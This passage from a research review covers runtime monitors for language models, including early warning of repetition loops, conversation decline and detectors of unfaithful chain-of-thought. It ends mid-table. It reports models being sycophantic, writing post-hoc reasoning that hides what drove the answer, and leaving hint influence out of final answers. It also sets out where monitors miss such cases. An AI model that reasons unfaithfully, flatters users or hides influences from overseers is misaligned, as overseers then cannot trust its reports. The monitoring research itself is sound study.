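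Itkin suggests that a model's internal activations might separate the tokens better, but the evidence is mixed. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, a GRU given Mistral-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.631 on that model's responses, compared with 0.833 for the 33 features. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.793. Furumai and colleagues used activations to classify tokens much more accurately in answers to RAGTruth's questions, but neither paper reports the delay, in tokens, between an onset and an activation-based alarm.

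## Whether the alarm comes before the failure

Itkin's detectors were meant to catch an unsupported passage soon after it began, and any alarm before the onset counted as a miss. For many purposes, such an early alarm would be more useful, because the system could still stop or change course before writing any unsupported text.

### Three monitoring tasks

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

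- **Response classification** judges a response as a whole once the model has completed it.
- **Failure detection** means noticing a failure at its onset or later, while the model is still writing.
- **Early warning** means raising the alarm before the onset.

HALT classifies responses, and CUSUM is a detection tool. HalluCana's classifier is meant to give early warning by predicting, before the model starts writing, whether the response will be factual.

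Whether an alarm detects a failure or warns of one can depend on what counts as the failure. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each step of a model's written reasoning when the model completes it. The monitor takes the problem and all earlier steps into account, and halts the model if it finds an error. This is detection if the failure is the faulty step, which the model has already written, but a warning if the failure is a wrong final answer, which the model has not yet given.

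### Why AUROC ignores timing

To calculate the AUROC of a monitor that scores every token, researchers usually give each response its highest token score, which discards that token's position. In the following invented example, the failure begins at token 4 and the alarm threshold is 0.8.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (onset) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
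| Monitor B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both monitors give the response a score of 0.9, so the response affects their AUROC equally. But monitor A raises the alarm one token before the onset, and monitor B raises it two tokens after.

De Negri and colleagues measured how large this discrepancy can be by altering the token scores of real probes in two ways. They either shuffled the scores within each response or set all but the highest to the minimum. Both changes leave the highest score, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. After shuffling, the first alarm came before the onset in 95% to 96% of the failures that triggered one. When only the highest score was kept, this happened in 1% to 2%. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because it moves scores from later text to earlier text.

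A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first relevant test or treatment, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Its predictions may have partly reflected the clinicians' suspicions.

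### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues propose PREWARN, an evaluation protocol that requires the start of each failure to be marked. It sets each monitor's threshold according to a false-alarm budget, then applies the same threshold to separate test responses. In each failing response, it compares the position of the first alarm with the point where the failure starts.

The early-warning rate is the share of alarmed failures whose first alarm came before the onset. It leaves out failures that triggered no alarm, so interpreting it also requires the detection rate. If a monitor raises an alarm on 90 of 100 failures, and the first alarm comes before the onset in 45 of them, its early-warning rate is 50%, but it gave early warning of only 45% of all failures.

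De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or passage until it reaches its token limit. They used eight-billion-parameter versions of Apertus and Llama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral. Each model wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and following instructions. A language model identified the loops and where they began, and human reviewers checked its labels on the test responses. The main test set contained 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral, or between 3% and 9% of each model's responses.

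The probes learned to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. A "frozen" probe reads the model's unmodified activations, while an "adapted" probe also trains small changes to the layers below it. Because the model itself must stay unchanged, an adapted probe needs a second run through those layers. The study compared the probes with six untrained signals and a monitor that flagged tokens at random. All were set to trigger an alarm on at most 5% of healthy validation responses.

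| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Windowed entropy | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Frozen probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| **First alarm before the onset** | | | |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Windowed entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe, same layer | 70% | 66% | 31% |
| **Median time of first alarm** | | | |
| Windowed entropy | 536 tokens after | 964 tokens after | 496 tokens after |
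| Frozen probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

On Apertus, windowed entropy and the frozen probe had almost the same AUROC, but the probe's early-warning rate was about six times as high. Windowed entropy had a lower early-warning rate than random alarms on all three models. But random alarms missed about two-thirds of the loops, and their rate covers only the loops they caught.

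AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing among probes. De Negri and colleagues trained 27 probes for Apertus in different ways and ranked them by what share of the 256 tokens before the onset each one flagged in the test data. Ranking the probes by validation AUROC matched this order only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Ranking them by the same early-warning measure on validation data gave a correlation of 0.94.

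### Loops and rising confidence

The surprise alarms described earlier go off when entropy is high. A loop has the opposite effect, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. An alarm for high entropy would therefore stay silent throughout the loop. The detector in the table inverts the signal:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{H}_t}$$

Here $\bar{H}_t$ is the average entropy over the most recent tokens, 512 of them for Apertus. A low average gives a high score.

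Suppose entropy averages 0.8 nats in ordinary text and 0.05 in a loop. The score is 0.56 in ordinary text, 0.70 when the loop fills half the window, and 0.95 when it fills the whole window. With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm comes only when the loop fills most of the window. A shorter window would react faster, but ordinary text contains short stretches that the model writes with near certainty. With windows of 64 tokens or fewer and a budget of 1%, the threshold had to be so high that the detector flagged almost none of the loops' tokens.

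No choice of window would make this detector a reliable early warning. The study marks the onset at the start of the passage the model later repeats. The first occurrence is new text, so if the passage is 100 tokens long, confidence starts to rise only about 100 tokens after the onset. Marking the onset at the first repetition instead would make every alarm, including those of the probes, look earlier relative to the onset.

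### Where the probes did worse

On Mistral, the frozen probe raised an alarm on 99% of loops, but mostly after the onset. It flagged 3% of the last 256 tokens before the onset and 5% of earlier tokens, so its flagging rate did not rise as a loop approached. Adaptation raised the early-warning rate to only 31%. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signal may be weak or absent in Mistral until the loop begins.

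The frozen probes also did worse on prompts from two sources left out of training, one on competitive programming and one on medical reasoning. The early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Some of this fall may come from the threshold, which was set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy responses but produced them on only about 0.3% of those from the new sources. On the original sources, a threshold set to allow 1% gave similar early-warning rates of 43%, 18% and 8%. Setting the threshold on examples from the new sources might therefore recover some of the loss.

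How often the warning came early depended heavily on the type of prompt. For Llama, an adapted probe at a different layer gave early warning of 95% of the loops on programming problems but only 2% of those on medical reasoning, so a hospital could not rely on the average of the two.

The probes may also succeed partly because they track response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began later than the point where a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flagged more tokens in healthy responses the longer they ran. The study's length rule triggers only at the token limit, so it doesn't show how well a shorter limit would warn of a loop. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that a single calibrated threshold is a simple and effective way to monitor a model, but they note that it ignores any tendency for scores to change as a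 response goes on.

De Negri and colleagues did not test PREWARN on hallucination, though they suggest applying it to invented names in future work. The results on loops may not carry over, because a loop lasts until the token limit, while the median unsupported phrase in RAGTruth is five tokens long. The 256-token warning window is also about twice the length of an average RAGTruth response. An unsupported stock phrase such as "He has no known drug allergies" may have no build-up for a probe to detect.

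### Reasoning that does not converge

Reasoning models can fail in a similar way, by continuing to reason without reaching an answer. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 113 problems and answered 96.5% of them correctly. It reached the limit on the other 87 and answered only 11.5% of them correctly.

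Oladri and colleagues then ran the problems again and tried to predict from the first 50 to 300 tokens whether the model would finish. These scores come from long before the failure, so here AUROC does measure early warning. At token 50, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used entropy, repetition and token count. At token 150, the best of the model's 28 layers reached 0.608. The probe beat the other classifier at eight of nine positions, but the average difference was 0.035 and not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

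Even these modest figures may be too high. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which makes worse-than-chance results appear better than chance. If they did this separately for each of the five test groups, which had about 40 responses each, an uninformative score would average about 0.58 instead of 0.5.

The probe may also have detected only how hard a problem was. AIME problems are numbered from 1 to 15, roughly in order of difficulty. In the first run, the model failed to finish 41 of the 59 problems numbered 11 to 15. Those counts imply that flagging all 59 would have given an AUROC of about 0.66, higher than the probe's in the second run. The probe's AUROC also didn't rise between token 50 and token 300, as it might have if the probe were detecting signs that the reasoning was going wrong.

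Oladri and colleagues say the probe isn't accurate enough for production use. They tested one model and always took its most likely token, a setting the model's developer advises against because it can cause repetition. The failure rate might be lower with ordinary sampling.

### Disturbances injected into a conversation

In a long conversation, the failure may develop over many turns instead of within one response. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure called bi-predictability for monitoring this:

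$$P = \frac{MI(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

In the experiments, $S$ is the conversation so far, $A$ is the model's reply, and $S'$ is the next message the model receives. $H$ is entropy, calculated from token frequencies in the text rather than from the model's probabilities. The numerator is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the conversation and the reply reduces uncertainty about the next message. If the three entropies are 9, 6 and 5 bits and the mutual information is 4 bits, $P$ is 4/(9 + 6 + 5), or 0.2. The maximum value of $P$ is 0.5.

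A Llama model with eight billion parameters played a student in conversations with three other models, which acted as teachers. After 30 ordinary turns, the researchers injected a disturbance of about 40 words at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. The disturbances were of three kinds:

- contradictions, which opened with words such as "That doesn't sound right"
- changes of topic
- non-sequiturs, such as a remark about having eaten a sandwich

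Hafez and colleagues report that bi-predictability and a related measure of asymmetry detected 100% of the disturbances of every kind, with every teacher. $P$ usually dropped sharply but sometimes rose.

This detects a change in the input, which is very different from giving early warning of a failure in the model. The disturbances altered the messages the student received, and the formula includes those messages, so a sudden mention of a sandwich changes the token frequencies whether or not the student's reply is good. The measure also needs the next message, so it can't flag a reply until the other party has responded to it.

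The published comparisons suggest that bi-predictability mainly measures the structure of a conversation. It correlated significantly with the similarity in meaning between messages in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with a language model's ratings of response quality in only 15. Hafez and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the conversations, so the 100% detection rate is hard to interpret. A monitor that raised an alarm at every turn would also detect every disturbance.

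In a follow-up, Hafez and Nazeri (2026) argue in *Bi-Predictability* that perplexity measures uncertainty about the output but not whether a conversation is still coherent. Bi-predictability may add information about coherence, but a coherent conversation can still contain wrong answers.

### A decline that starts at the first turn

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied that situation. In each 100-turn conversation, a user reported changes to something like a warehouse's stock or a budget, and every turn included a question with an exact answer. Şenol ran 30 conversations each with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. In one version, the model received the full conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse.

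With the full conversation, accuracy averaged about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but only 0.08 to 0.11 over turns 21 to 100, depending on the model. This collapse occurred even when the questions got no harder. With the summary, accuracy averaged 0.65 to 0.71 over turns 21 to 100.

Şenol also calculated three measures that don't require knowing the right answer. Consistency is how often repeated samples give the same answer, and stability is how similar their reasoning is. Coherence is high when neighbouring steps in the reasoning do not contradict each other. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation.

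| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Coherence barely changed and stability rose. Consistency fell, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model that has recorded the wrong stock level can reason from it without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong answer every time.

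Şenol tested whether these measures could support an alarm in three ways, and none succeeded:

- **Catching the initial collapse.** A detector needs normal conversations for setting its threshold, but accuracy collapsed in those as well. In most configurations, even a detector that could see the accuracy itself had no threshold that kept false alarms within 5%.
- **Catching a scheduled increase in difficulty.** With the state summary there was no collapse, so the only decline came from questions that became harder at planned turns. A rule based on coherence flagged 11 of 18 such conversations for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma. However, it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations in which the difficulty never changed.
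- **Raising the alarm before accuracy fell.** In a later analysis, the coherence alarm came before the accuracy alarm in three of the five GPT-4o-mini conversations where both went off. For the other two models, this happened in only one of nine.

A single conversation also contains limited evidence. Suppose a monitor could see whether each answer was right and averaged the results over $W$ turns in $m$ conversations. To detect a fall in accuracy 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the fall $\delta$ must be at least

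$$\delta \geq \frac{1.645\,\sigma_0 + 0.842\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the fall. If accuracy starts at 0.8 and the window is 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is 0.24 in one conversation and 0.10 if the monitor pools six. This is for a single check. In simulations of monitors that check at every turn, a single conversation needed a fall of about 0.5 for 80% detection within 33 turns, while the scheduled changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3.

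Lack of evidence explains only some of the failures. More conversations would help a monitor with access to accuracy, which is usually unavailable in deployment, but would not fix a measure such as stability, which moved in the wrong direction.

### Sudden disturbance and gradual decline

The two conversation studies differ mainly in what their detectors could use as a baseline. Hafez and colleagues had 30 undisturbed turns to define normal behaviour, followed by abrupt changes at known times, so a detector only had to flag a turn that differed from those before it. In Şenol's conversations, the decline began almost immediately. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averaged about 0.26 over the first 30 turns, so a monitor that used those turns as its baseline would have treated a model that was already failing as normal.

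Injecting disturbances works well for testing whether a signal responds to a particular change, because the researchers know exactly when the change happened. It doesn't show whether the signal responds to failures that arise without an injected disturbance, or how often it goes off in ordinary conversation. Studying natural decline tests the failure that matters in use, but the onset is harder to define and the cause is harder to isolate. For example, Şenol's summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier answers and supplied the correct state all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these prevented the collapse.

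The results are compatible, because Şenol did not test bi-predictability and Hafez and colleagues did not test conversations in which accuracy gradually declines. Şenol also did not collect token probabilities or calculate semantic entropy, so it is unknown whether a surprise signal would have warned of the collapse. The rise in stability is some reason to doubt that it would have, since a model that repeats the same wrong answer has low semantic entropy. Şenol suggests comparing the model's answer with one it gives without the conversation history. Like the context gap, this would measure how much the answer depends on a particular text, but here strong dependence could be the warning sign.

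## Telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning

In Şenol's conversations, models wrote stable, consistent reasoning while their answers went wrong. A model can also write correct reasoning that ends in the right answer, even though it arrived at that answer some other way.

### Correct, valid and faithful reasoning

A reader can judge written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, by three separate properties:

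- Its steps are correct.
- The answer follows from the steps.
- The steps reflect what produced the answer, which is faithfulness.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model how many apixaban tablets Mr Lee needs for a month. The prompt contains his record and an old order form for 60 tablets. The model writes: "He takes two tablets a day. A month is 30 days. He needs 60 tablets."

If the model had misread the record, written "three tablets a day" and answered 90, its first step would be false, but the answer would still follow from the steps and the reasoning could be faithful. If it had written the correct steps and then answered 90, the answer would not follow from them.

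Reasoning can be unfaithful even when the text has no visible flaw. Suppose someone changes the old form to 56 tablets, and the model now writes: "He takes two tablets a day. A month's supply is 28 days. He needs 56 tablets." This version and the earlier one are each reasonable alone, because both use a common supply period. But in both, the model took the number of tablets from the form and then wrote steps that lead to it, without mentioning the form.

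Reasoning of this kind can be fluent and unsurprising. Once the answer is fixed at 60, the steps only have to connect a familiar question to that number, so their wording is easy to predict. A high-entropy alarm would not go off, just as it does not for "He has no known drug allergies."

### Applying the two signals to reasoning

Surprise carries over directly. A monitor can average the entropy of the tokens in each step, and do the same for the answer. For groundedness, the reasoning takes the place of the source. The equivalent of the context gap compares the answer's probability with and without one of the steps:

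$$\text{dependence}(c_i) = \ln P(a \mid q, C) - \ln P(a \mid q, C \setminus c_i)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the question, $C$ is the full reasoning, and $C \setminus c_i$ is the reasoning without step $c_i$. If removing the step "A month is 30 days" lowers the probability of the answer "60" from 0.95 to 0.40, the dependence is 0.86 nats, but if the probability only falls to 0.93, the dependence is 0.02 nats.

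Researchers also alter steps, for example by inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. Or they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. Cutting it after each step in turn shows when the model settled on its answer. The probabilities of "60" in this table are invented.

| Reasoning so far | The model works out the number | The model copies the form |
|---|---|---|
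| None | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| "He takes two tablets a day." | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| "A month is 30 days." | 0.95 | 0.95 |

By the last step the two cases look the same, but in the second the steps added almost nothing.

A small change in probability doesn't prove unfaithfulness. The model may fill in a missing step by itself, another step may repeat the same information, or the model may correct an inserted mistake. Even a model that had the answer before writing anything could have done the same calculation internally, in which case the written steps would still describe that calculation.

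A large change doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the form led the model to choose 30 days instead of 28, the answer does depend on that step, but the reasoning leaves out why the model chose it. These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written text, which is only part of faithfulness.

Only the entropy of the steps and the answer is available during generation without extra model runs. Asking for an early answer takes a short extra run after each step. The monitor can do this while the model continues, because the extra run doesn't alter the main text. Removing or altering a step takes at least one new run per change, and the monitor has to wait for the original answer before it can compare it with the new one.

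### How FaithCoT-Bench labelled responses

To test these signals as detectors, researchers need responses labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,183 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered biology questions and multiple-choice questions on logic, common misconceptions and algebra.

The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the model chooses an answer first and then constructs steps to justify it. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. About 42% of the unfaithful responses were post-hoc and 58% were spurious. The most common signs were skipped steps (24%) and explanations that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others (20%).

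Two annotators with expertise in language model reasoning labelled every response independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had little confidence, checked each other's labels, and discarded any case they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 81 and 97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Because this was measured after discussion, it doesn't show how often two people would reach the same verdict separately.

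Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, so their annotators relied on visible signs in the text as a practical substitute. But a skipped step mainly shows that the answer doesn't follow from what the model wrote. The reasoning about Mr Lee's tablets skips no steps, so an annotator would probably label it faithful.

Some labels are also debatable. When asked what "coma" originally stood for, one model traced the word to Greek, gave its meaning as "deep sleep", and concluded that it had not stood for anything. This was the correct option, but the annotators labelled the reasoning unfaithful because they thought the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. A reader could just as well think the conclusion follows from the Greek origin.

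According to these labels, 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong answers had unfaithful reasoning. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of faithful reasoning. Some of the difference may arise because gaps in reasoning are easier to notice when the answer is wrong.

### How well the detectors matched the labels

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors, including random guessing. Perplexity, answer tracing and information gain use the model's probabilities. Answer tracing follows the probability of the final answer from step to step, as in the table of invented values, and expects it to rise if the reasoning is faithful:

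$$\Delta_i = P(a \mid C_{1:i}) - P(a \mid C_{1:i-1})$$

Here $C_{1:i}$ is the reasoning up to position $i$. Information gain measures how much the uncertainty of the reasoning text falls when the model is given the question. It resembles the context gap, with the question in place of the source.

Five detectors check whether the answer changes when they add mistakes, remove steps, demand an early answer, paraphrase the steps, or reorder the answer options. They would miss a fall in the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 if the answer itself stayed the same. The last two detectors are LLM judges. One looks for errors in individual steps, and the other assesses the faithfulness of the whole response.

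These are the results for Llama's responses to the logic and algebra questions, with kappa measuring agreement with the annotators.

| Detector | Logic: F1 | Logic: kappa | Algebra: F1 | Algebra: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | −15.3 | 37.4 | −10.0 |
| Perplexity | 19.2 | −10.3 | 36.1 | −0.7 |
| Answer tracing | 45.9 | −15.6 | 30.8 | −3.3 |
| Information gain | 51.2 | 8.3 | 20.2 | −2.5 |
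| Adding mistakes | 47.9 | 12.3 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Removing steps | 27.6 | −7.6 | 46.2 | 28.0 |
| Early answering | 48.6 | −10.7 | 53.3 | 33.7 |
| Paraphrasing | 47.9 | 4.6 | 42.9 | 21.1 |
| Reordering options | 52.6 | 6.2 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Judge, step by step | 59.4 | 17.0 | 70.3 | 48.1 |
| Judge, whole response | 77.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 | 63.2 |

The three probability-based detectors did no better than chance. Across both open models and all four subjects, their kappas ranged from −20 to 9, compared with −21 to 7 for random guessing. The range for random guessing also shows how noisy the results are with an average of only 74 responses per model and subject.

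A detector can have this failure and still get a high F1. On Llama's biology answers, answer tracing had an F1 of 76.2 but a kappa of only 5.4. If 60% of responses were unfaithful, a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 75 and a kappa of 0.

Adding mistakes worked best in algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before, but its kappa there was 54 for Llama and 11 for Qwen. In biology, its kappa ranged from −15 to 28 across the four models. Shen and colleagues suggest that changes to reasoning about facts often affect steps that the answer doesn't depend on.

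The whole-response judge agreed best with the annotators, but the comparison favours it because both look for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text, and the benchmark's published evaluation prompt describes those signs in much the same terms as the annotators' instructions. Answer tracing might correctly detect that a model had settled on its answer early and still be marked wrong because the text looked sound to the annotators. The results show that probabilities don't predict what a careful reader would call unfaithful, but are weaker evidence about whether probabilities can reveal reasoning written after the fact.

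On questions about misconceptions, the judge's F1 was 76 for Qwen's responses and about 52 for GPT-4o-mini's and Gemini's. Shen and colleagues infer that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning, but F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful responses are rarer. On the logic questions, the judge's kappa was higher for GPT-4o-mini (58.8) than for Llama (45.6), so the evidence for a general trend is mixed.

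### Uncertain answers and undisclosed dependence

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, avoid human labels by comparing the steps that an answer should depend on with those that it does depend on. A capable language model first draws a graph of the reasoning. For each step, and for the answer, the graph shows the smallest set of earlier steps from which it can be derived. The measure then divides the information that the answer receives from the reasoning into two parts:

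$$D_{1,Y} = I(Y;\, A_{\text{other}} \mid q, A_{\text{support}}), \qquad D_{2,Y} = I(Y;\, A_{\text{support}} \mid q)$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $A_{\text{support}}$ the steps that support it in the graph, and $A_{\text{other}}$ all the other steps. $I$ is mutual information. Answer unfaithfulness is the share that comes from outside the support:

$$\text{Unfaith}_Y = \frac{D_{1,Y}}{D_{1,Y} + D_{2,Y}}$$

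Suppose the model also wrote "The last order was for 60 tablets" as an aside. In the graph, the answer depends only on the daily dose and the number of days. If those two steps provide 1.5 nats of information about the answer and the aside provides another 0.5, answer unfaithfulness is 0.25. Overall unfaithfulness uses the same calculation, but first sums both amounts over every step and the answer.

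Liu and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to hidden influences. They told a model that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to mention being told this. Average answer unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. Overall unfaithfulness did not rise. The measure therefore responds where expected, but these differences between averages are small and don't show that it can classify individual responses.

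They then compared unfaithfulness with the average entropy of the answer's tokens. The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$) for the largest of the five models, Qwen3-30B.

| Correlation with answer entropy | Mathematics (MATH) | Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH-2) | Combining facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unfaithfulness | 0.644 | 0.796 | 0.595 |
| Information from outside the support, $D_{1,Y}$ | 0.801 | 0.883 | 0.856 |
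| Overall unfaithfulness | 0.044 | 0.145 | 0.086 |

Across all the models and datasets, answer unfaithfulness had a correlation of between 0.330 and 0.796 with answer entropy, but overall unfaithfulness had no clear association with it. Liu and colleagues also compared each step's unfaithfulness with that step's own entropy. This correlation weakened as steps got further from the answer in the graph, and it was negative for some distant steps. An entropy threshold that works for the answer could therefore flag faithful steps and miss unfaithful ones if a monitor applied it to early steps.

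These correlations suggest that answer entropy, which takes almost no computation, could replace a measure that needs a reasoning graph and many extra calculations. But part of the correlation may come from easy cases. If the answer just repeats a number from the previous step, the model is nearly certain of it with or without the other steps, so entropy and $D_{1,Y}$ are both close to zero. The correlation also implies that unfaithful answers tend to be uncertain, and an entropy alarm would miss the unfaithful answers that the model gives confidently.

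The measure works poorly when a model's answer is fixed before it starts writing. If the model copied 60 from the order form, the reasoning would add almost no information about the answer. Both $D_{1,Y}$ and $D_{2,Y}$ would be close to zero, so their ratio would mean little.

Neither answer unfaithfulness nor overall unfaithfulness was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. On Qwen3-30B, answer unfaithfulness was somewhat lower for wrong answers than for correct ones in both mathematics sets, but higher on the questions that combine facts.

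### Comparing the text with the model's circuits

Another approach is to look for a mismatch between the written steps and the model's internal computation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, do this with a detector called CIE-Scorer. Its first author also led the work on FaithCoT-Bench. It relies on circuit tracing, which approximates a network with simpler components and estimates how much each one contributed to a prediction. The detector works as follows:

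1. In each sentence of the reasoning, it discards the tokens with the lowest entropy. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, regenerates the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change.
2. It selects the tokens with the largest effects, giving extra weight to high entropy, and traces the circuits behind them.
3. It builds one graph of the reasoning from these circuits and another from the model's ordinary activations for the written sentences.
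4. It calculates the distance between the two graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The detector learns from labelled responses to make this distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on FaithCoT-Bench with Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't compare their detector with the benchmark's strongest one, the judge that assesses the whole response.

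| F1 on Llama's responses | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 60.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| Judge, whole response | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.6 |

The circuit-based detector has a higher F1 than the judge in three subjects, but the margins mean little with so few responses, and its F1 is far lower in logic. On algebra, one of the three, the judge was more accurate (82% against 77%). These results do not yet show an advantage from looking inside the model. They also can't show whether the detector finds cases that a reader would miss, because its training and test labels came from people who read the text.

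Entropy was useful, but only for helping to decide where to check, as in HalluCana. The detector's F1 fell by 13 points on average when it selected tokens by entropy alone, and by 9 points when it selected them only by the effect of replacing them.

The detector is too slow to serve as a runtime warning, because it has to regenerate part of a sentence for every candidate token before it can trace any circuits. Its main advance over CRV, an earlier circuit-based method, is that it uses less memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four subjects, and selecting tokens before tracing circuits cut peak memory use by about half.

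### Detecting the effect of a nudge

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues get their labels from the model's behaviour instead of its text. They ask a question many times with and without an added suggestion, and check whether the answers change. Two of their nine tasks are about such influences.

For the sycophancy task, a model reads a moral dilemma from Reddit and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. It does this 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times after the user has stated an opinion. The answers given after the opinion count as sycophantic if fewer than 15% of the neutral answers agreed with the opinion and stating it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points. Dilemmas where the opinion had almost no effect provide the non-sycophantic examples. The detector receives one piece of reasoning written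 after the user stated an opinion and classifies it as sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

In the hint task, the prompt includes a statement that a Stanford professor thinks a certain option is correct. That option is always correct, so a detector can't do well just by flagging wrong answers.

The labels are based on behaviour, unlike those in FaithCoT-Bench, but they are still uncertain for individual responses because some answers labelled sycophantic would have been the same without the nudge. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this.

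The score multiplies the share of influenced responses the detector catches by the share of uninfluenced responses it correctly passes. A detector that catches 80% and passes 70% scores 0.56, and random guessing scores 0.25. The baselines included GPT-5.2 reading the reasoning, several kinds of probe on the model's activations, and TF-IDF, a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

Most methods did well on new examples of the same type as the training data. In the sycophancy task, GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 when given a few labelled examples, and a linear probe scored 0.81. When the questions changed from moral dilemmas to whether Reddit comments were sarcastic, both GPT-5.2 and the probes fell to about chance. Their AUROCs fell less, which suggests that much of the drop came from a decision threshold that didn't transfer to the new questions.

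Scores on the hint task also dropped, but by less. When the questions changed to physical common sense, GPT-5.2, given no examples, fell from 0.77 to 0.46, and TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, scored highest on the new questions, at 0.67.

A surprise signal detected sycophancy unexpectedly well. Ivanova and colleagues stopped the reasoning at the end of each sentence, forced the model to answer, and measured the entropy over the possible answers. This entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with their best methods. They treat the entropy as a confounder, since the model may be easy to sway on these questions simply because it is unsure.

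That confounder could still be useful in a runtime warning, because an uncertain answer to a question that contains somebody's opinion deserves a closer check whether or not the opinion determined the answer. But the signal only measures how easily the model could be influenced, so a warning doesn't establish that the opinion influenced the answer.

Probes had a clearer advantage in predicting whether a model would finish reasoning within the next 100 tokens, a task related to non-convergence. Their AUROCs were above 0.90 even after training on other kinds of questions, while GPT-5.2 predicted that the reasoning was about to end in nearly every example. Activations can therefore contain information about the course of the reasoning that a capable reader doesn't get from the text.

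### What reaches the final answer

Many reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and a shorter answer for the user. *LIE TO ME* (Young, 2026) tested how often each text mentions an influence on the answer. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, for example, and another cited an answer key obtained without authorisation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the option in the hint.

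A search for keywords related to each hint found them in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, classified a slightly different set of 10,506 cases by where the keywords appeared:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
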